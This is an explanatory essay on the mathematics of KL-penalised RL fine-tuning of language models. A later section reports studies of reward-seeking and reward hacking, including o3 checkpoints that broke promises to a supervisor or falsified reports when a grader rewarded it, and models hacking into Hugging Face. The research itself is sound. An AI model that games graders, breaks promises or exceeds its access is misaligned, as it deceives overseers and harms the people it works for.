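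Reverse KL, KL(model ‖ target), is an average over the model's outputs, while forward KL, KL(target ‖ model), is an average over the target's. Suppose β = 0.25 and a model always writes D. Its reverse KL is only 0.55, because D is likely under the target. Its forward KL is infinite, because B has a probability of nearly a third under the target and zero under the model. The starting model's KL is about 2.31 in both directions. By reverse KL, the model that always writes D is therefore much closer to the target than the starting model, which puts 60% of its probability on A, a completion with almost no probability under the target. Reverse KL heavily penalizes completions that are unlikely under the target, but penalizes a model fairly lightly for leaving out good ones.

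Supervised training minimises forward KL, because the dataset supplies samples from the target. In reinforcement learning the samples come from the model, and reverse KL is an average over those samples. The penalty makes the reward depend on the model's parameters, so differentiating it adds a second term to the policy gradient. Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues show that this term averages to zero, for the same reason that a baseline's contribution does. A developer can therefore subtract β log(πθ/π0) from each completion's reward and otherwise train as before, although there are several ways to estimate the penalty from samples.

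### A target that can be scored but not listed

With four completions, we can calculate Z by hand. For a language model, Z is a sum over every text the model could produce. With a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁰⁸ texts of twenty tokens, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Some things about the target are still easy to compute. The reference model gives π0(y), the grader gives r(y), and their combination π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) is the target probability apart from the factor Z. In a comparison of two completions, Z cancels:

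π*(y) / π*(y′) = ( π0(y) / π0(y′) ) × exp( (r(y) − r(y′)) / β )

So a developer can tell that one answer should be forty times as likely as another without knowing how likely either should be.

Z is also the average of exp(r/β) over samples from the starting model, so it can be estimated from a batch of samples. But rare completions can dominate the average. In the example, the true Z at β = 0.25 is 51.7, and D contributes 29.8 of that. D is missing from 85% of batches of 16, and the estimate from those batches is around 22.

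Generating text from the target one token at a time is no easier. Getting the right probabilities for the next token requires multiplying each candidate token's probability under π0 by the average of exp(r/β) over everything π0 might write after it, then rescaling the results to sum to 1.

If we know the highest possible reward, we can sample from the target without any training. We draw a completion from π0, keep it with probability exp((r − highest reward)/β), and otherwise discard it and draw again. The completions we keep follow the tilted distribution exactly. In the example, this keeps 23% of draws at β = 1 and 1.7% at β = 0.25. On a hard problem with a small β, it could take millions of draws to get one answer. Training does that kind of heavy computation once, and the trained model then produces good completions directly, though their distribution only approximates the target.

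### Stopping early

Under the replicator equation, the logarithm of each completion's probability changes at the rate r minus the average reward. The average is the same for every completion. If training runs for a time t (the learning rate times the number of steps), each completion's log-probability has therefore changed by t × r plus something common to all of them, and

πt(y) = π0(y) exp(t r(y)) / Z

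This is the tilted distribution with β = 1/t. Stopping at time t without a penalty gives the same result as training to the end with a penalty of 1/t. The single replicator step in the earlier table had a learning rate of 1, so it reached exactly the target for β = 1. Four such steps would reach the target for β = 0.25.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves a version of this, which it calls the tilt identity, for a model that chooses among strategies with different success rates. Each strategy's logit changes at a constant rate proportional to its success rate.

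Tan and Hong solve the case with both a penalty and a finite training time. The reward in the exponent is then multiplied by (1 − exp(−βt))/β. Early in training this factor is close to t, its value without a penalty, and it later levels off at 1/β. With β = 0.25, a run takes until about t = 12 to get 95% of the way to its final tilt. An unpenalised run passes the same point before t = 4 and keeps going towards D.

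A tilt can also describe a single update. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) describes the policy-gradient step as a move, in reverse KL, towards a tilted copy of the model that generated the batch. The exponents of successive tilts add, so ten exact tilts with β = 10 would equal one with β = 1, and the total has no upper limit if training continues.

All of this relies on the replicator rule, but ordinary training follows something closer to the plain gradient. In the running example, the plain gradient took B to about 95% before D recovered, while B's share in the tilted distributions never exceeds 55% for any β. So an unpenalised run stopped when B was near 95% would not be at the target for any penalty.

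This discrepancy matters less when the objective includes a penalty. The plain gradient multiplies each push by the completion's probability, but it still stops changing the distribution only when all the net rewards are equal, which happens only at the tilted distribution. Both rules therefore reach the same distribution, though by different paths.

### The filtered model

With a pass-or-fail reward, the tilted distribution multiplies the starting model's odds of passing by exp(1/β), because every passing completion gets that factor and every failing one gets a factor of 1. A β of about 0.228 multiplies the odds by 81. The target pass rate is then 98.8% on a problem that the starting model solves 50% of the time, 90% on one it solves 10% of the time, and only 45% on one it solves 1% of the time.

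The same β therefore sets a different target pass rate for each problem. Dymetman suggests choosing the pass rate first and calculating β from it. For a target of 90%, β would be 0.23 if the model starts at 10%, 0.45 if it starts at 50%, and infinite if it is already at 90%, because no change is needed.

Korbak and colleagues use the same device for goals about proportions, such as having half of a model's outputs mention a woman. Their target multiplies the probability of every output that mentions a woman by a constant factor, chosen so that half of the outputs do. A grader that sees one completion at a time cannot judge the overall proportion. But the target is a tilted distribution, so giving each output that mentions a woman a fixed bonus, together with a suitably chosen penalty, would have the same optimum.

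As β shrinks towards zero, the factor exp(1/β) grows without limit, and the target probability of the failing completions goes to zero. The passing completions keep the same odds relative to each other. The limit is the filtered model p*, the starting model conditioned on passing. If A fails and the rest pass, p* gives B 75%, C 22.5% and D 2.5%.

The filtered model also has the smallest KL divergence from π0 of any distribution that always passes. If p is the starting pass rate, then for every such distribution q,

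KL(q ‖ π0) = KL(q ‖ p*) + log(1/p)

The last term is the smallest penalty a model can have if it always passes, here log(1/0.4) = 0.92. The penalty is 1.20 for always writing B and 4.61 for always writing D. These two models and the one with the smallest penalty all score exactly 1 at β = 0, but any positive β breaks the tie. This is why *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyses training with a penalty that shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.

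But the tie-break is very weak. At β = 0.001, the filtered model's penalised reward is only 0.0003 higher than that of always writing B. A network that cannot match p* exactly could make up that difference by passing 0.03 percentage points more often. This is one way a model can lose variety while its objective improves.

Dymetman shows that a developer who takes p* as the natural target cannot drop β and aim at p* directly with reverse KL. KL(πθ ‖ p*) contains the ratio πθ(y)/p*(y) for every completion the model might produce. A softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, so the model always has some chance of writing A, for which p* is zero. The ratio for A is therefore infinite, and so is the divergence. A model that fails one time in a billion has the same infinite divergence as one that fails half the time, so there is no gradient to follow. The tilted distributions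 also have an infinite reverse KL from p* for every positive β, even though they get arbitrarily close to p* as β shrinks.

Forward KL, KL(p* ‖ πθ), avoids this problem because it averages over passing completions only, so it is finite as long as the model gives each of them some probability. For the tilted distribution at β = 0.25, it is 0.027. Fine-tuning on filtered samples from the starting model minimises this quantity, because the completions that pass the filter are samples from p*. This is why such fine-tuning, unlike a policy gradient, preserves the starting odds.

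### From control theory to Bayesian inference

The mathematics comes from the control of physical systems. Dymetman traces it to Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007. In Todorov's version, a controller is penalized for the KL divergence between how a system moves under control and how it would move without it. Taking exponentials turns a difficult non-linear equation for the best policy into a linear one. In the linear equation for a language model, the average of exp(r/β) over everything the starting model might write from a given point equals the average of that same quantity one token later.

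In 2017, Jaques and colleagues applied this kind of penalty to models that generate sequences. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used it with human feedback on language models, but they mention the tilted optimum only briefly and don't derive it. In 2018, Levine published a tutorial on control as inference, a framework that treats choosing good actions as a probability problem. One assumes that the outcome was optimal and infers which actions probably led to it.

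*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) applied this framework to language models. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to one. The tilted distribution has the same form, with the starting model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood and the target as the posterior.

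For exp(r/β) to be a probability, the reward must not be positive. We can ensure this by subtracting a constant from every reward, which changes Z but not the target. In the four-completion example, subtracting 2 gives likelihoods at β = 1 of 0.135 for A, 0.368 for B and C, and 1 for D. Korbak and colleagues suggest a more natural case, in which the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, the posterior is then what the starting model would write, given that the text is inoffensive.

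Exact inference would require Z, so training does variational inference, which searches among the distributions the network can represent for the one closest to the posterior in reverse KL. The penalised reward is a lower bound on the log-probability of the evidence, and raising the bound brings the model closer to the posterior.

On this view the penalty puts the prior into the training objective, rather than being a patch to stop the model from writing gibberish. The Bayesian reading also separates two ways training can go wrong. The developer can specify the wrong posterior, for example by using a bad reward, or specify a good one but fail to approximate it, and more training helps only with the second problem.

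### Is reinforcement learning the wrong frame?

Korbak and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models. It treats the model as a decision-maker choosing the best action, so the optimum is a model that produces only one text. They see this as a flaw in the objective that neither a better reward nor perfect exploration would fix. Even if one completion were the best, they wouldn't want the model to produce only that one, because a spread of answers shows how uncertain the model is, and because in translation the most probable output is often poor.

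Their main evidence is that maximising reward with no divergence term leads to degenerate text, and that minimising a divergence works well even without reinforcement learning. Other researchers had seen the degenerate text in translation, summarisation, dialogue and several other tasks. Generative Distributional Control, for example, minimises forward KL and got results comparable to those of KL-penalised training. From this evidence, they conclude that both methods work because they minimise a divergence.

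The equivalence is a theorem, but it holds in both directions, so it can't establish by itself which description is better. That depends largely on whether variety is worth having for its own sake, as it plainly is for a poem or a brainstorm. For a sum with one right answer, or an agent deciding which command to run next, most people would want the model to always choose the best option. A developer who wants ten different poems could also reward the set of ten for being different, which is a more direct way to encourage variety than keeping the model near the distribution of internet text.

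In this Bayesian inference, the developer chooses β and so sets the strength of the evidence, which is ordinarily a fact about the world. Lowering β from 1 to 0.25 raises each likelihood to the fourth power, as if the same observation had been made four times independently, and nothing in the problem determines whether one or four is the correct count. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account gives little guidance on how to choose settings like β. They also take the reward model as given, although it is a proxy for what people want and a trained model can exploit its errors.

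They also acknowledge leaving one regularity unexplained. Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that during RLHF the average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The tilted distributions behave this way too, at least near the start. For a small tilt t = 1/β, the gain in reward is about t times the variance of the reward, and the divergence is about t²/2 times the same variance, so the gain is roughly proportional to the square root of the divergence. In the four-completion example, the ratio of the gain to that square root is 0.75 at β = 1 and 0.76 at β = 0.25. A real run need not pass through tilted distributions, so this is a partial explanation at best.

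O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu argue more generally, in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, that the popular version of reinforcement learning as inference neglects exploration. A learner has to consider how its actions affect what it will find out. In the running example, the posterior at β = 0.25 gives D a probability of 58%, but the model still has to produce D before the grader can score it. The posterior describes where training should end but doesn't help the model find D.

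Developers have started to leave the penalty out, which is perhaps the most awkward fact for the Bayesian reading. Dymetman cites two papers from 2025, by Liu and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues, that advocate dropping it for long chains of reasoning on the grounds that it restricts the model too much. If training without the penalty gives useful models, then maximising reward alone doesn't always lead to degenerate text, at least within the length of a normal run. A defender of the Bayesian reading can answer that clipping and early stopping also keep the model near its prior. That is a fair description of a replicator run, which is at an exact posterior whenever it stops. It is only a loose analogy for the plain gradient, because a plain gradient run may stop at a distribution that isn't a posterior for any β.

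## What does a reward function leave unspecified?

The tilted distribution depends on the reward, and in RLHF developers don't write the reward down either. They train a reward model on raters' comparisons, and that model's scores then shape the distribution that training aims at.

### From comparisons to rewards

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking things from pairwise contests. It gives each completion a score r. A rater shown X and Y picks X with probability

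P = exp(r(X)) / ( exp(r(X)) + exp(r(Y)) )

Solving for the scores gives

r(X) − r(Y) = ln( P / (1 − P) )

The difference in reward is the log-odds of the raters' choice. If 60% of raters prefer X, the difference is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. If 90% prefer X, it is about 2.197.

Training lowers the network's cross-entropy loss on the raters' choices, and this loss is lowest when the network reproduces the raters' split. On a pair that splits 60 to 40, that happens at a reward difference of 0.405, where the average loss is 0.673. The loss is 0.693 at a difference of zero and 1.618 at an overconfident difference of 4.

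Adding 5 to the reward of every completion for a prompt leaves the differences between those rewards unchanged, so comparisons within a prompt can't determine that constant. The constant changes neither the expected policy gradient nor the tilted distribution, so training doesn't depend on it. It matters only when someone compares scores across prompts, for instance by discarding every completion that scores below 2. Bradley–Terry training gives no reason to think that a 2 on one prompt is as good as a 2 on another.

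### The scale of the reward

The scale does affect the target. Putting the Bradley–Terry difference into the ratio of two target probabilities gives

π*(X) / π*(Y) = ( π0(X) / π0(Y) ) × ( P / (1 − P) )^(1/β)

The target odds are the starting odds multiplied by the raters' odds, with the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The table shows how often the target produces X when X and Y are the only two options and start out equally likely.

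| Raters who prefer X | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 54% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 83.5% | 98.3% |
| 90% | 90% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |

At β = 1 the target reproduces the raters' split, and at β = 0.1 it turns a modest majority into near-unanimity. The reward model has learned the same reward difference of 0.405 in both cases, so neither result comes from a mistake in the reward model. The match at β = 1 also depends on X and Y starting out equally likely. If Y starts out ten times as likely as X, the target gives X 13% at β = 1 and 85% at β = 0.1.

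Some training algorithms discard the scale of the reward. Suppose a model only writes X or Y for some prompt. GRPO divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which is proportional to the difference between the two rewards, so the difference cancels. If a group contains both completions, its advantages are the same whether raters preferred X to Y by 51 to 49 or by 90 to 10. A developer who uses a reward model with GRPO may therefore train the model as strongly toward a narrowly preferred completion as toward a clearly preferred one.

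If every rater prefers X, the best-fitting difference between its reward and the alternative's is infinite, and the loss keeps falling slightly as the network widens the gap. The size of the gap then depends on when the developer stops training, or on whatever else limits the network's outputs. The same can happen when only one person judged a pair that raters would split 60 to 40 on. The network can learn about that split only by generalising from similar pairs that other people judged.

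### Disagreement among raters

A 60% majority for answer X over answer Y can arise in different ways. Every rater might find the two nearly equal and pick X a little more often, or six raters in ten might always want X and the other four always want Y. The pooled comparisons are identical in both cases, so the reward and the target are too. A model that writes X 98% of the time disappoints hardly anyone in the first case, but in the second it gives four people in ten the answer they want only about 2% of the time. The comparisons alone don't include the information needed to separate the two groups, but a developer could do so by recording who made each choice and giving the reward model a description of the user.

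Pairwise preference labels don't record how strongly raters feel either. If 60% of raters mildly like a joke in a reply and 40% find it offensive, a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to their choices still scores the version with the joke 0.405 higher.

Bradley–Terry also assumes that preferences fit on a single scale. If three equal groups of raters rank three answers as X, Y, Z; as Y, Z, X; and as Z, X, Y, then two thirds of raters prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. No three scores can reproduce these preferences. The best fit gives all three answers the same reward, so it predicts an even split on each pair, when raters actually split two to one.

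### Completions that no rater compared

Suppose raters have compared completions X and Y but have never seen a third, W. The loss on the comparisons is the same whether W's reward is equal to X's or 10 points higher. The network will still output a number for W, based on the features W shares with completions the raters saw.

A small β gives that guess great influence. Let X and Y start at about 50% each and W at one in a million, with β = 0.1 and the raters split 60 to 40 as before. If the network happens to score W 2 points above X, W's odds relative to X grow by a factor of exp(20), or about 485 million. The target then gives W 99.9% of the probability. (Whether W deserves it is a question about errors in the reward, and about how far a penalty can guard against them.)

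The data can also fail to determine how two groups of completions compare, even when raters saw both. If raters compared formal answers only with other formal answers, and casual ones only with casual ones, the data rank the completions within each style but don't show whether raters prefer formal answers to casual ones. The target still has to give each style some total probability, so it fixes a balance between them that the data don't determine.

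### Recovering the reward from the distribution

The formula for the tilted distribution can be solved for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging,

r(y) = β log( π*(y) / π0(y) ) + β log Z

The last term is the same for every completion of a prompt, so it is one of the harmless constants. Up to that constant, the reward is β times the log-ratio of the target to the starting model.

In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues used this relation to train on comparisons without a separate reward model, a method they called Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO. They put the model in training in place of π* and substituted the result into Bradley–Terry. The constants cancel, leaving

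P(X over Y) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −β log( πθ(X)/π0(X) ) + β log( πθ(Y)/π0(Y) ) ) )

A developer can compute every quantity in this formula for a given pair, and so can adjust θ directly until the formula predicts the raters' choices. In the 60–40 case at β = 0.1, the model has to go from producing X 50% of the time to producing it 98.3% of the time. The log-ratios times β are then 0.068 for X and −0.338 for Y, which differ by 0.405 as required.

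*Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) notes that any current model is the optimal policy for the reward β log(πθ/π0). So every distribution that gives some probability to every completion is the target of some reward. In the four-completion example, suppose a developer wanted A, B, C and D to each appear 25% of the time. At β = 1, the rewards that produce this are −0.88 for A, −0.18 for B, 1.02 for C and 3.22 for D. D gets the highest reward because it started out rarest, regardless of its quality.

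Rewards can therefore express any such distribution in principle, but a reward defines a target only together with a starting model. If a developer used the same four rewards on a model that produced each completion 25% of the time, the target would give D 86% and A 1.4%. People who design rewards generally think about which answers are better and rarely compute the proportions their rewards imply. For a real language model, they couldn't list those proportions.

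### Several requirements, one number

A developer who checks several requirements still has to turn the results into a single number, even with verifiers, which look more exact than raters. Yamashita and colleagues give the example of three programs run on three tests. The first passes tests 1 and 2, the second passes only test 3, and the third passes only test 1. A reward for passing everything gives all three programs zero, so the target keeps their starting odds relative to each other. A reward equal to the share of tests passed gives them 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3. If the three are the only options and equally likely at first, the target at β = 0.1 gives the first program a probability of 93%. The first program improves on the third because it passes the same test and one more, but it fails the test that the second passes, so the preference for the first over the second comes entirely from the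 decision to count tests.

The POLPO method uses only the improvements that the tests establish. One program beats another if it passes every test the other passes and at least one more. If each passes a test the other fails, the method leaves them unranked. The scores in the ranking formula are the same β log(πθ/π0) as in DPO.

They tested it on a version of FizzBuzz, an exercise in which a program prints "Fizz" for multiples of one number, "Buzz" for multiples of another and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both. Each program was tested on 60 inputs. With POLPO, the model reached a 90% chance of writing a fully correct program after about 100,000 samples in all five runs. With the all-or-nothing reward, it did not reach 90% within 512,000 samples. The share-of-tests reward performed in between. It failed, for example, when the two numbers were 3 and 11. The model passed 98% of tests on average,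 but its chance of handling the input 33 correctly was 0.03%. The only multiple of both numbers up to 60 is 33, so a program that always gets it wrong can still earn 59/60 of the reward.

The task was tiny by language-model standards, and the policy was small enough for exact calculation, but Yamashita and colleagues also report gains on ordinary coding benchmarks.

### Reasoning that no verifier checks

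A verifier that checks only the final answer gives the same score to every chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before answering) that leads to the right result, so the reasoning can change a good deal without lowering the reward. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Koller (2026) studies one such change, the odd and sometimes nonsensical language that has appeared in models' reasoning. Koller proves that RLVR permits unlimited drift of this kind, while supervised fine-tuning does not. This fits the fact that only supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of how the reasoning should be worded.

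In Koller's experiments, drift arose on new reasoning tasks, where the required behaviour couldn't be drawn out of the base model. Koller also proves that limiting the drift limits the expected reward. The earlier result on the filtered model suggests why new tasks might cause more drift. A model that always passes must have a KL divergence of at least log(1/p) from a starting model that passes with probability p. This minimum is 0.69 when the starting model passes half the time and 13.8 when it passes one time in a million. A model that has to move much further has more room to pick up strange wording, although KL divergence is not itself a measure of strange wording.

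### How a trait spreads

The reward does not specify how the model should reason, and this matters most when we ask what the model has learned to do in general rather than which answers it now gives. We can study this by tracking a trait, which is any property that some completions have and others lack, such as opening with a compliment or checking the arithmetic twice.

Let T(y) be 1 if completion y has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. The trait's frequency is Σ π(y) T(y). Under the replicator equation each π(y) changes at the rate π(y) × (r(y) − average reward), so the frequency changes at the rate

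Σ π(y) T(y) ( r(y) − average reward ) = average of (T × r) − (average of T) × (average of r)

The right-hand side is the covariance of the trait with the reward. Biologists will recognise a case of the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. For a trait that is either present or absent, with frequency f, the covariance works out as

f (1 − f) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

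Suppose B and D in the four-completion example both begin with the word "Certainly". The word's frequency is 0.31. Completions with it have an average reward of 1.032, and the others average 0.130, so its frequency starts to rise at 0.31 × 0.69 × 0.902 = 0.193 per unit of training time. After one full replicator step it reaches 0.51, though the grader may never have considered the first word. Training spreads whatever well-graded completions have in common, because the covariance between a trait and the reward is the same whether the trait caused the reward or only occurred alongside it. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to add or remove the trait and see whether the score changes.

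With a KL penalty, the relevant covariance is between the trait and the net reward, r − β log(π/π0), and the trait stops spreading when that covariance reaches zero. Over many prompts, the covariances within each prompt are averaged. Being more common on easy prompts does not by itself make a trait spread, because the baseline removes the difference in reward between easy and hard prompts.

The covariance rule is exact only for the replicator. Under the plain gradient, "Certainly" starts to spread at about 0.081 per unit of time, less than half as fast as under the replicator. With other numbers, the plain gradient can move a trait in the opposite direction to the replicator. If a rare completion with a very high reward shares a trait with a common bad one, the covariance may be positive while the plain gradient lowers the trait's frequency, mostly by making the bad completion less likely.

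Some evidence suggests that real training resembles this picture. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found that different patterns of reasoning kept fairly stable success rates during reinforcement learning, while the frequency of each pattern changed. If a pattern's advantage stays at 0.2, its share under the replicator equation grows from 1% to 50% in about 23 units of time (ln(99)/0.2), and most of that growth comes late.

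*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* applies similar reasoning to a model's motives. It predicts that a pattern of thought will spread to the extent that it causes behaviour that gets it reinforced, and that patterns that are already likely when training starts have an advantage. Until recently, such arguments were almost entirely verbal. In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research wrote the paper and checked the framework against several reinforcement learning pipelines. The framework is meant to help developers identify and address the pressures that make misaligned traits more common.

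### Reward-seeking and reward-hacking

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. A model reward-hacks when it does something its designers didn't intend and gets a high reward for it. It is reward-seeking when it reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts on the conclusion. A program that learned to spin a boat in circles to collect points in a racing game was reward hacking, but it wasn't reward-seeking because it had no concept of reward. A coding model that considers faking its test results, but decides against it because a grader would probably notice, is reward-seeking without reward hacking.

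A coding model that considers cheating but decides against it gets the same score from a verifier on the training prompts as one that never considers cheating. The two may still behave very differently if they conclude that nobody is checking.

Why would reward-seeking spread if it earns no more than plain competence? Meinke's toy model in *Physics of RL* (2026) gives one answer. In each training environment, a model reasons about reward with probability p. Its expected reward is s when it does and l when it doesn't:

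average reward = p × s + (1 − p) × l

Training can raise p, and it can also raise s and l by making the model better at the task in either way. Differentiating gives a push of p(1 − p)(s − l) on the log-odds of p and (1 − p) × l(1 − l) on the log-odds of l. Suppose reward-seeking is rare but helpful, with p = 0.01, s = 0.6 and l = 0.4. The push on p is then 0.002 and the push on l is 0.24, about 120 times as strong. If the model learns both equally readily, ordinary skill, l, catches up with s long before reward-seeking spreads, and the push on p is zero once they are equal.

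Now suppose there are 100 such environments, and that reasoning about reward carries over completely from one to another, since every environment has a grader, while ordinary skills don't carry over at all. The 100 pushes on p add up to 0.2, close to the push on each ordinary skill, which is still 0.24. With more environments, reward-seeking prevails. Meinke calls the smallest number of environments needed for this the critical diversity. It rises as the starting probability of reward-seeking falls, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. Simulations with up to 10,000 randomly varied environments gave a similar result, provided that reward-seeking helped on average and carried over at least as well as ordinary skills.

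This argument depends heavily on its assumptions, and Meinke calls several of them unrealistic. Two of them are that each completion is either reward-seeking or not, and that ordinary improvement at a task doesn't help the reward-seeker. Diversity also favours any general skill that carries over between environments, including skills like arithmetic that aren't reward-seeking. In the extreme, a model could also memorise a good action for every training environment and never represent reward.

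### Measuring reward-seeking in o3

A reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants, so an experimenter can't tell them apart by their behavior in those cases. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by changing what the model has learned about its grader. The experiments used four checkpoints from an OpenAI run that trained o3 for capabilities, without safety training.

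They took a harmless choice of coding style, such as whether to build a list in Python with a compact expression called a comprehension or with an explicit loop. Then they fine-tuned two copies of a checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts. In one copy's documents the grader rewarded comprehensions and users preferred loops, and in the other copy's it was the reverse. The measure is

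grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader favours them − share of comprehensions when users favour them

A model that ignores the grader and serves users should have a negative gap, and a reward-seeker a positive one. The two parties must have opposing preferences because, in early trials with only one party, a model would infer that whatever one authority liked, the others probably liked too. The researchers also kept the preference out of the prompt, because a capable model may recognise a preference stated there as a test.

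They repeated this for three style choices and every pairing of four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law). Counting both directions, this gave 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint, which they ran on 14 coding evaluations. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. In pairings without the grader, the gap stayed flat or changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on two of the four main evaluations (short Python tasks and a task about keeping promises). It was smaller on the other two, where the change for some pairings was uncertain or slightly negative.

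The most striking numbers came from the promise task, in which the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, then finds that it can't finish the job without it. Højmark and colleagues compared two sets of documents. In one, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while leadership demands honesty, and in the other these preferences are swapped.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise, grader rewards completion | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty |
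|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from about 0.75 to 4.2 in log-odds. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. But the late checkpoint's behaviour changed mainly when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. It already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewards completion had little effect. The early checkpoint became more honest after either set of documents, and the researchers suspect that so much text about honesty simply made the subject more prominent.

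To check the method, they built three models from OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please one authority. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right authority every time. On the other three evaluations, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, which they attribute partly to a bias in the original model. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. The average gap on the comprehension question rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

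Later checkpoints might have followed the grader more because they absorbed the documents better, or because they reasoned for longer and so recalled the documents more often. Højmark and colleagues found that neither possibility adequately explained the trend. The flat results for the other authorities support this conclusion, since better absorption should have widened those gaps too. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a case that needed no invented documents. When asked for a random odd number, a late checkpoint answered 4 after the prompt included a stray block of metadata showing a grader that rewarded even numbers.

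### The attempt on Olmo 3

All four checkpoints came from one run at one company, but Meinke, a co-author of the o3 study, thinks models in general are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. He points to an incident in which models hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, even though training had surely never rewarded this directly.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and found no such effect. The work was a project for a training course, and its code and outputs are public.

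The o3 run may have been much larger and more varied, though OpenAI hasn't published its size. If Meinke's toy model is roughly right, a run on fewer kinds of task could stay below the critical diversity and produce no reward-seeking. The Olmo result would then support the theory but count against the idea that any RLVR is enough to produce reward-seeking.

The starting models differ as well. Geodesic argues that the traits a model brings into heavy reinforcement learning deserve more attention because early advantages tend to grow. Olmo 3 went through supervised fine-tuning and then DPO before RLVR. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* (2026) measured how often the model remarked that it was being tested, a trait related to reward-seeking but distinct from it. These remarks became much more common with supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply with DPO and increased again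 with RLVR. They roughly doubled between Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1, which had about three more weeks of RLVR on the same training data. If reward-seeking follows a similar course, DPO may have left Olmo 3 with very little of it, and the run may have ended too early to bring it back.

Alternatively, the measurement may have failed. It works only if the model has a concept of a grader for the documents to modify, and recalls the documents while writing code. Højmark and colleagues found that recall was low in some environments even in their own experiments. A less capable model might absorb the documents but never use them, and its gap would then be near zero whatever its target. One check would be to train a copy of Olmo 3 to please graders, as Højmark and colleagues did with gpt-oss-120b, and see whether the method detects it.

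The Kimi K2.5 result makes scale alone a less convincing explanation for reward-seeking. That model is large, but its gap was only 2 points before Redwood trained it to cheat, compared with 33 points for the unmodified gpt-oss-120b. Reward-seeking varies a great deal between models that have all been through reinforcement learning.

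## How is the tuned model kept near its starting point?

The starting model enters the training objective only through the KL penalty. Developers estimate that divergence by averaging the log-ratio over sampled completions, and each completion's log-ratio is a sum with one term per token:

log( πθ(y | x) / π0(y | x) ) = Σ log( πθ(yt | x, y1, …, yt−1) / π0(yt | x, y1, …, yt−1) )

In the penalty code Lambert gives, both copies of the model process the finished text in one pass and return each token's probability. The reference model never generates text, which saves computation, but it has to stay in memory throughout.

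### The k1 and k3 estimators

The plain log-ratio of a sampled token is an estimator known as k1. It is right on average but noisy, and it is negative whenever the model draws a token that has become less likely. In 2020 John Schulman proposed an alternative, k3. Writing u for the ratio π0/πθ at the sampled token,

k1 = −log u

k3 = u − 1 − log u

The average of u over samples from πθ is Σ πθ × (π0/πθ) = 1, so the extra term u − 1 in k3 averages to zero, and k1 and k3 have the same mean. The model that began with "tea" and "coffee" at 0.5 each has moved to 0.9 and 0.1. For "tea", k1 is 0.588 and k3 is 0.143. For "coffee", k1 is −1.609 and k3 is 2.391. Weighted by the new probabilities, both estimators average 0.368, which is the true divergence.

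k3 is appealing because it has very little noise when the model has barely moved. If the probability of "tea" has risen only from 0.5 to 0.6, the divergence is 0.020. A single k1 sample has a standard deviation of 0.2, ten times the divergence it estimates, while a k3 sample has one of about 0.006. This advantage disappears by the time the probability reaches 0.9.

### Right value, wrong gradient

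Training follows the gradient of the penalty, and an estimator with the right average can still have the wrong gradient. A change in θ affects the average penalty in two ways. It changes the estimate attached to each completion, and it changes how often the model draws each completion:

∇ Σ πθ k = Σ πθ ∇k + Σ πθ k ∇log πθ

Adding the estimate to the loss produces only the first term of the gradient, because automatic differentiation can't pass through the sampling. The policy gradient treats a reward as a fixed number, so subtracting the estimate from the reward produces only the second term.

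With k1, the first term is the average of ∇log πθ, which is zero for the same reason that a baseline contributes nothing on average. So k1 in the loss adds noise to the gradient but doesn't change its average, while k1 in the reward gives the correct gradient. With k3, neither placement is correct. For a completion of one token, k3 in the loss gives the gradient of the opposite divergence, KL(π0 ‖ πθ), and k3 in the reward gives the correct gradient minus that one.

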